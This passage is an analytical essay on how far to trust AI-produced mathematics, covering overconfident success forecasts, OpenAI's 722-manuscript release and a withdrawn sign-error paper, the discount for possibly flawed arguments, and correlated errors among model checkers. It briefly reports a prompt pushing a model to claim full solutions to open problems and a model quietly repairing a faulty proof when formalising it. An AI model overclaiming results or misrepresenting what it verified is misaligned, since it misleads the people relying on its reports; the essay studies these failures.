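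*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of Lean statements started at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three sources of error. The translation into Lean may be wrong, the written statement may omit a detail, or the written statement may itself be wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the collection's statements. People who inspect the results mostly find faults in the statements, so an unexpectedly easy proof of a hard conjecture is a reason to reread the conjecture.

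The problem also affects proofs in ordinary language. Google's mathematics system Aletheia proposed solutions to 212 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 63 correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 under the intended one. An answer to the wrong version can still be a useful start. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem was vague, and an AI system first proved one version of it. After people in an online forum agreed on the intended version, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it.

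A correct Lean proof does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

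### Selection and effort

The model chose its own problems and kept only those with a forecast of at least 50%, so the study can't show whether its low forecasts are accurate. This selection may also have made the 51-point gap larger than the model's average error on conjectures in general. If a model's forecasts are right on average across all conjectures but contain random errors, those that reach 50% will include many that are too high by chance, and the model will solve fewer of these problems than it forecast. The selection doesn't excuse the forecasts, though, since a calibrated model would allow for its own errors.

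Effort was not fixed across problems, and the paper does not specify the prompts, the number of attempts or the computation used for each. If the copies of the model worked longer on problems with high forecasts, they would have solved more of them for that reason alone, which would make the ranking look better. The time allowed is also unclear, because the original list referred to several weeks of work by an investigator rather than one or two sessions. The model's list had also wrongly described five solved problems as open, so some of the nine solutions might repeat published work without anyone having noticed yet.

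A probability of success is hard to interpret unless the budget is stated. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and capped the spending on each conjecture. The share they resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. With $200 per conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43 out of 100. This result doesn't suggest that its forecasts in geometric analysis were nearly right, because the OEIS conjectures involve simpler objects and most have probably received little attention. But the design avoids two problems with the forecasting study, because every conjecture had the same budget and a Gemini model, not GPT-5.6 Sol, selected the conjectures. Researchers could repeat the test with a forecast before each attempt and include other models, since Khaitan and colleagues tested only one.

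### Forecasts and finished answers

A forecast of success is about an attempt that hasn't happened yet, so it depends on the available time and tools as well as on ability. Confidence in a finished answer is different because the answer is already right or wrong. People need the forecast to decide where to spend money, and the confidence to decide whether to believe a proof.

A model can be bad at forecasting whether it will solve a problem but good at judging whether its finished proof is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were far too high, but on 75 of the 78 problems it failed to solve, its work ended with partial progress and no claim of a solution. Khaitan and colleagues did not ask the model for the probability that each finished proof was correct, so their figures can't show how well it judges its proofs.

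In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of estimate on the same 100 programming tasks. One copy of each model estimated the chance of success from the task and the existing code. Another copy estimated it after seeing the finished change.

| Model | Success rate | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
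| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before seeing the work than after, although the differences are within sampling error. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because an essential setting was hard to determine. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing plausible code, but the code failed. As with the reductions in geometric analysis, work that looked nearly right made the model too confident.

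Telling the models to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2 Codex, estimates fell about equally for successes and failures, so simply relabelling the estimates would have done as well or better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failures, which suggests that they found real bugs, but these differences were not statistically significant.

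In mathematics, a Lean check can replace the model's judgement of whether a proof is valid, but many AI-written proofs don't have one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in OpenAI's large release of October 2026 came with a complete Lean certificate, and that OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

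## A sign error in OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

The three proofs that OpenAI withdrew were among 722 manuscripts that the company published online on 6 October 2026. It grouped them into 372 families of related results, such as a main theorem and its consequences. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

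The prompt may have encouraged the model to claim success. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the prompt included an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was open. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this instruction gives a model little reason to admit failure.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a plus where a minus belongs or the reverse. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that these revisions ranged from repairing proofs and correcting claims to clarifying hypotheses and fixing an outdated citation.

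The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, and OpenAI added two new ones a few weeks later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals.

### What one withdrawn paper claimed

One of the three, "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians describe features of such a shape, including its holes, with objects called cohomology classes. Some classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations, such as a curve on a surface. A class is algebraic if it is a combination of these classes, with whole numbers or fractions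 as coefficients. Every algebraic class meets a certain condition, and classes that meet it are called Hodge classes. The conjecture, which *Hyperkähler sixfolds, abelian fourfolds of Weil type and a Hodge class* (2026) states more technically, is that every Hodge class is algebraic.

An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional version of the surface of a doughnut, and an eightfold has eight dimensions, counted in complex numbers. Weil classes are Hodge classes on abelian varieties with a particular extra symmetry, and "split" is a further condition on these varieties. *McMullen's Curve, the Weil Locus, and the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Sixfolds* (2026) notes that mathematicians have rarely managed to prove Weil classes algebraic. The mathematician Markman did so for all fourfolds of this type and for split sixfolds, and *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (2026)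 relies on the sixfold result. A proof for split eightfolds would have been the next step.

The claim about eightfolds may still be true even though its proof was withdrawn. It is true if the Hodge conjecture is, and someone may yet repair the proof or find another. OpenAI has added a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap, according to Infobae.

### How one slip spreads

A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof, as an invented example shows. Suppose an author wants to prove that a Weil class w is algebraic. She builds an algebraic class out of smaller shapes and calculates that it equals w + w, or 2w. Dividing by two shows that w is algebraic too. But if the second term should have been −w, the class she built is w − w, which is zero. Zero is algebraic whether or not w is, so her proof fails even if all her other calculations are correct.

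A long proof gives such a slip many places to occur. If a proof has 500 steps and each is right with a probability of 0.9999, independently of the others, the probability that it contains no error is

0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = e^(500 × ln 0.9999) ≈ e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951

So about one such proof in twenty has an error somewhere, although the author gets only one step in 10,000 wrong.

| Probability that a step is right | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
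|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

The last column is relevant to this release. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 families and found that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages. At 25 steps per page, a 200-page manuscript contains 5,000 steps.

Papers inherit errors from the papers they depend on. Suppose one paper sets out a construction in 500 steps, and a second paper uses it and adds 500 more. The second paper's argument is free of error only if all 1,000 steps are right, and the probability of that is about 90%. A referee who checks only the second paper will miss an error in the first. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised to see an error spread across several manuscripts.

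The same could happen elsewhere in the release. Xie describes three papers that claim counterexamples to well-known conjectures about operator algebras. All three use the same construction, so a defect in it could affect them all. The main paper has no Lean formalisation.

The calculation gives the chance that a proof has no errors, which is lower than the chance that its theorem is true, because authors can often repair a faulty step, as OpenAI did in some of the 14 revised papers. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a model's errors tend to cluster in the same proofs, more of its proofs will be free of error at the same average error rate, and the flawed ones will contain several errors each.

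### How much of the release had been checked

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. thezvi reports that the withdrawn papers had none. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification.

These percentages depend on what counts as checked. Xie initially labelled 19 of the 38 families as formalised, but for the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, the label applied only to the symmetric case. The repository's catalogue marks the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked", and Xie did not run the Lean files.

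Reports differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits unnamed experts. Both could be right if the experts were working on the audit. Either way, OpenAI's checks before publication missed the error.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a checking program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify uses one AI agent to propose possible errors and another to judge whether each is real. Liu helped develop the proof-writing systems presented alongside OSVerify and describes it as one of "our" agents, so this is a developer's account of their own tool.

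The eleven papers all claimed progress on central problems and are not a random sample. Even if they were, the absence of fatal errors in eleven papers would only support, with 95% confidence, a fatal error rate below about 24%. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the eleven had a fatal error (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

Liu gives another example, a proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory that he wrote with two colleagues and help from AI. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found one, even though it ran on an older OpenAI model. Twelve checks that find no error are weak evidence that a proof is correct if they all tend to miss the same mistake.

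OSVerify misses errors too. In one test, the developers deliberately ran it on a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, and allowed it to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. It rejected 58% of the invalid solutions to research-level problems, while a majority vote among 16 separate judgements rejected 36%.

The withdrawal of three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) does not establish the release's error rate. Most of the unformalised papers had had no close outside check within a day of publication, so they may contain undetected errors. All three withdrawals also came from a single error. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose papers at random, check each one thoroughly and count the fatal errors.

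thezvi argues that OpenAI's verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more by now. That is some evidence about the famous results, which attract the most readers. It is weaker evidence about a 200-page paper in a field with few specialists, and the mistakes in the eleven preprints show that errors can survive a first review.

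### How mathematicians judged the release

One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies a stronger limit of 1/2, but nobody had previously proved any fixed limit below 1. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," referring to one of the highest honours in mathematics.

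Steven Strogatz singled out a result on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The claim is that the work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25. The previous record exponent was about 2.37. thezvi also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history. These reactions are mostly about how important the results would be if correct. According to Xie, the matrix result has a Lean formalisation, so there is more reason to believe it than most of the others.

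Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers estimate the model's reliability, particularly if OpenAI also disclosed how many finished "proofs" it had rejected before publication.

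Other critics found the papers hard to use. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expects the community to take time to accept the results.

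The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September 2026 to protect mathematics as a human activity, objected to the release as a whole. It called publishing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. International Business Times reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but that the group did not endorse the findings.

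Townsend thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI did wait for Lean verification before announcing a later result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. In a statement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI says that its models produced a written proof on 9 September and that it finished the formalisation on 16 October. The gap of about five weeks gives some idea of how long this policy can delay the announcement of a long proof. The blog post still complains that OpenAI announced the result without releasing the details.

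### Whether the model had any warning

OpenAI has not published a stated confidence or an internal record for the withdrawn papers. It released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. So outsiders can't tell whether the model gave the wrong sign a probability of 55% or 99.99%, or whether it got the sign right in other attempts.

A different model's doubts about the results are hard to interpret. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". This would be useful evidence if the model rarely described correct proofs that way. Lee could have tested that by also showing it some of the results that have Lean proofs.

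OpenAI could investigate the sign error by having its model redo the faulty calculation many times without seeing the original. If the sign varied between attempts, repeating important calculations before publication would be an easy way to catch similar errors. If the model got the same wrong sign every time, as Llama repeatedly answered "hydrogen gas", OpenAI would need a different check, such as a Lean proof or a second derivation by another method.

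## The particle collider argument: allowing for a flaw one cannot see

Anyone who read OpenAI's manuscripts on the day of their release had to decide how far to trust arguments that might contain an undiscovered error. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed a way to allow for such errors. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that collides protons at close to the speed of light. Critics feared it could destroy the Earth, and physicists had written reports arguing that it could not.

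### A risk of one in a billion

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A). Rewriting the other term in the same way gives

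**P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)**

The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that one in a thousand arguments as good as this one is flawed, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change it. Even if the report's figure were zero, the risk would still be about one in a million.

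The correction matters mainly for extreme figures. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would change it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A flaw could just as easily make a moderate estimate too high as too low, but there is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any value of P(X | not A) will be higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument lowers a confidence close to 100%.

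### The safety reports

Critics of the colliders named three dangers. A collision might push space into a state of lower energy that would spread at the speed of light. It might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The main reply was that the Moon and the stars have survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause constantly, many at much higher energies.

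In 1999, the physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used this reply to calculate the risk from an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). They put the chance of it producing dangerous strange matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' figure.

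In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the earlier figure. Ord and colleagues stress that experts had missed the flaw, but correcting it did not overturn the conclusion.

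Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth, each needed only if the previous ones fail. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth in its natural lifetime, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

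According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. That figure can only be for P(X | A), because the overall risk could be that low only if the second term of the formula were also below 10⁻⁴⁰. No record of past arguments could justify that much trust in a new one.

Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the LHC's risk acceptable. A catastrophe would kill at least the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a probability that low and called for further analysis.

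This last step is the least secure, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster given a flaw. Most mistakes in a safety argument would leave the Earth as safe as before, so a value far below 0.15% is defensible, though it rests on judgement rather than calculation. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this can't rule out a small risk, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too.

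### An AI's analysis at 99.99%

The formula works for any conclusion that depends on an argument. Suppose an AI system analyses whether a bridge can carry a heavy load and concludes, with 99.99% confidence, that it can. Suppose also that one in 200 of its analyses has a fatal flaw, and that the conclusion is then right half the time:

P(right) = 0.9999 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.9974

Allowing for flawed analyses raises the chance of error from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 385, and those flawed analyses account for 96% of the new figure. If the system refined its calculation until it could state 99.9999% confidence, the probability that its answer is correct would rise only from 99.74% to 99.75%. Halving the rate of fatal flaws instead would raise it to 99.87%.

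| Share of analyses with a fatal flaw | Conclusion then right 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.98% | 99.94% | 99.90% |
| 1 in 200 | 99.94% | 99.74% | 99.54% |
| 1 in 50 | 99.79% | 98.99% | 98.19% |

Which column to use depends on the question. If experts already believed a theorem, it is usually true even when a proof of it is flawed, as may be the case for OpenAI's withdrawn paper on eightfolds. A flawed calculation of an exact number, however, will usually give the wrong number.

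The correction applies only to confidence that comes from the argument itself. If 99.99% is instead the measured share of many similar analyses that reached the right conclusion, it already accounts for the flawed ones, and discounting it further would count them twice.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) made this distinction for a general audience in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Internal confidence is the probability that a model or argument produces, while external confidence also allows for the chance that it is wrong. In Alexander's example, an election model from the polling site FiveThirtyEight gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If such models fail in one election out of 100, and then do no better than a coin toss, the external confidence that the incumbent will win is 99.5%.

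*In defence of epistemic modesty* similarly distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights", say 80%, from their credence after considering what equally informed people think, say 60%. It recommends publishing the 80%, because readers who combine several people's adjusted figures would count the same opinions more than once. In much the same way, an AI system could report the confidence its analysis gives and, separately, how often such analyses have turned out to be flawed.

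Alexander's post builds on an earlier discussion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that anyone could reach 99.99% confidence even in "53 is a prime number". Yudkowsky's test, which de Blanc (2008) quotes in *Infinite Certainty*, is to imagine making 10,000 independent statements like this, with a new procedure for each. He expected more than one failure. A person whose 99.99% confidence was accurate would make one error on average, and more than one about 26% of the time.

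The test seems too pessimistic about 53. To confirm that 53 is prime, one only has to check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it, and the check can be repeated in a minute. Over 10,000 statements, many errors would come from tiredness or from harder statements, and neither is a reason to doubt that 53 is prime. Yudkowsky also did not reject all small probabilities. Ord and colleagues credit him with the point that nobody could run a lottery if people could not correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million.

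### An author who expects an error

Makinson (1965) described a related problem with long texts in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes every statement in her new book, but readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one will contain mistakes too. Makinson's real example is a textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose author thanked his colleagues and took the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

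Both attitudes seem reasonable, since the author has good grounds for each statement and has learned from experience to expect errors. Yet they contradict each other, because the preface is false if every statement in the book is true. Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the whole set is not. He admitted that this is unwelcome, because the author would then have to change her beliefs to make the set rational without knowing which one to give up.

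Probabilities remove the contradiction. Suppose a book or an AI system's report makes 500 independent claims, each with a 99.5% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

The author can consistently be 99.5% sure of each of the 500 claims, be 92% sure that at least one is false, and expect two or three errors. This requires giving up a principle that many people find natural, that someone who reasonably believes two things may also believe that both are true. Applied repeatedly, the principle would lead from 500 well-supported claims to the conclusion that all of them are true, which is almost certainly false.

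The 8% figure depends on the claims being independent. If all 500 came from one database that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all are true would be 99.5%. An error in a book also does less damage than an error in a proof, since one false date in a history doesn't make the other dates wrong.

### Which past cases set the flaw rate

The formula requires a value for P(not A), which varies widely depending on the error records used to estimate it. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly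 in rounding or copying.

If the conclusion of a flawed analysis is right half the time, these rates would put confidence in the bridge between 94.5% and 99.99%. The higher figure is too high because retractions miss the flaws that nobody noticed, and the lower figure is too low because most rounding errors are not fatal. OpenAI withdrew about 1 in 240 of its manuscripts, which is close to the rate in the bridge example, but that figure also misses unnoticed flaws.

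Ord and colleagues propose narrowing the estimate by asking about three sources of error separately. Let T mean that the underlying theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

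The division helps with the bridge because it shows which errors each check can address. Rerunning the numbers in separate software raises P(C) but doesn't fix a model that leaves out the wind. The division still requires judgement, since someone has to decide which earlier models resemble this one.

### Doubt about the doubt

The argument for discounting might itself contain a flaw, and so might any estimate of that flaw. Ord and colleagues accept that their reasoning applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that one should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The risk is then

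0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still about 100 times the report's figure, so even severe doubt about the method reduces its result only by a factor of ten.

Further layers of doubt need not change the answer much. For the bridge, allowing for flaws lowers the confidence by 0.25 percentage points. A 10% chance that this correction is wrong would add back 0.025 points, and a 10% chance that the second adjustment is wrong would subtract 0.0025. The changes shrink quickly enough to stop after a step or two. This assumes that the doubts don't grow from layer to layer, and Ord and colleagues concede that no argument can fully account for the possibility of its own failure.

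Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no known mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel out. The colliders were different because physicists had described specific ways the machines might cause harm.

### A discount that is the same for every answer

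Suppose a user lowers the system's confidence from 99.99% to 99.74% on each of 1,000 analyses. The user now correctly expects two or three of the conclusions to be wrong, but still can't tell from the scores which ones. Because every score falls by the same amount, the discount improves calibration but not discrimination.

A small drop in confidence can still change a decision. If the loss from a collapse would be 1,000 times the benefit of crossing, the engineer should send the load across only if she is more than about 99.9% confident that the bridge will hold. She would send it at 99.99%, but at 99.74% she should first pay for another check. A smaller loss would not justify the trouble, which is why Ord and colleagues reserve their analysis for high stakes.

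The discount can also vary between analyses. It should be larger for an analysis with 200 steps than for one with five, and larger for an argument in ordinary language than for a proof in Lean. But two analyses of the same length and type will still get the same discount, even when only one of them is wrong.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses the formula to look for signs of error in individual answers. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 90% when asked directly. When asked for the parts, it gives 50% for an intermediate statement A, 80% for X if A is true, and 40% for X if A is false. The formula then yields 60% for X, so the model's figures can't all be right. For every model tested, answers with a large gap between the two figures for X had two to five times the error of coherent ones. This check needs no answer key, but it would miss false beliefs that are consistent with one another.

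### What a second checker is worth

Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication as the most effective remedy for hidden flaws. Independence matters a great deal. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 1% of flaws (0.10 × 0.10) get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of the flaws the first misses, 6% (0.10 × 0.60) get past both.

The table applies this to the bridge analysis, assuming that the checkers never reject a sound analysis. Its third column uses Bayes' rule. For example, with one check, 0.05% of all analyses (0.5% × 10%) are flawed and pass, while 99.5% are sound and pass.

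| Checks passed | Flaws missed | Flawed analyses among those that pass | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 200 | 99.74% |
| One | 10% | 1 in 1,991 | 99.965% |
| Two, sharing most misses | 6% | 1 in 3,318 | 99.975% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 1 in 19,901 | 99.987% |

A checker that shares most of the first one's misses removes 40% of the remaining flaws, while an independent one removes 90%.

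### How often different models make the same mistake

The pessimistic case is close to what researchers have measured for leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a reference answer. The judges were right about 92% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if the judges had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. In the two-checker example, a shared miss rate of 6% gives almost exactly the same correlation, since (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.56.

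A majority vote among the three judges was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached about 98%. Hossain and colleagues found that hard questions explain only part of the overlap in the judges' errors. Adding five small open models to a group of six leading ones made the errors more varied but also more frequent, and the larger group's vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Faulty reference answers may exaggerate the correlation, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

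An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if different companies had built them. This matters because a user who compares two models' answers is warned of an error only when the answers differ. If a second model erred on 60% of the questions the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the user would get no warning for 36% of the first model's errors.

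How much models' errors overlap varies by subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human range comes from other research, so the gap is approximate.

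Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong, so no vote among the models or rule for choosing between them could score above 94.8%. Based on correlations between pairs of models, all 67 were expected to fail on only about 2% of the problems, so measuring pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true share that every model gets wrong is 3.0% to 8.1%.

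### Whether a second model can supply the missing warning

A second model could still help detect errors that a first model makes with full confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how low a probability the second model gives to the first one's answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, among the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

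The second model has to be a different model, not a copy of the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small model with a copy of itself that stored its parameters less precisely. Disagreement between the two detected errors with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the model's own uncertainty. Copies of the same model also fail together. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of a Claude model all misread a teammate 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, though mostly because some teammates were hard for any copy to read.

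*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on longer work, which is closer to checking an argument. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were planted in them. In a new session, the same model found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of those 56. Together, the two models found 85 errors and missed 65, while two sessions of Claude found only 64 between them. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed.

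GPT-5.4 therefore added more than a repeat by the same model did, though less than an independent reviewer would have. Part of its advantage may come from being the better reviewer, because two sessions of GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and nobody checked it by hand. The mixed pair was also among the better ones in the data. Reviews take time, and only about 28% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects that already existed.

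An organisation that relies on two models can run a similar test on its own work. It would plant known errors in a sample of documents, have both models review them, and count how many of the errors missed by one model are caught by the other.
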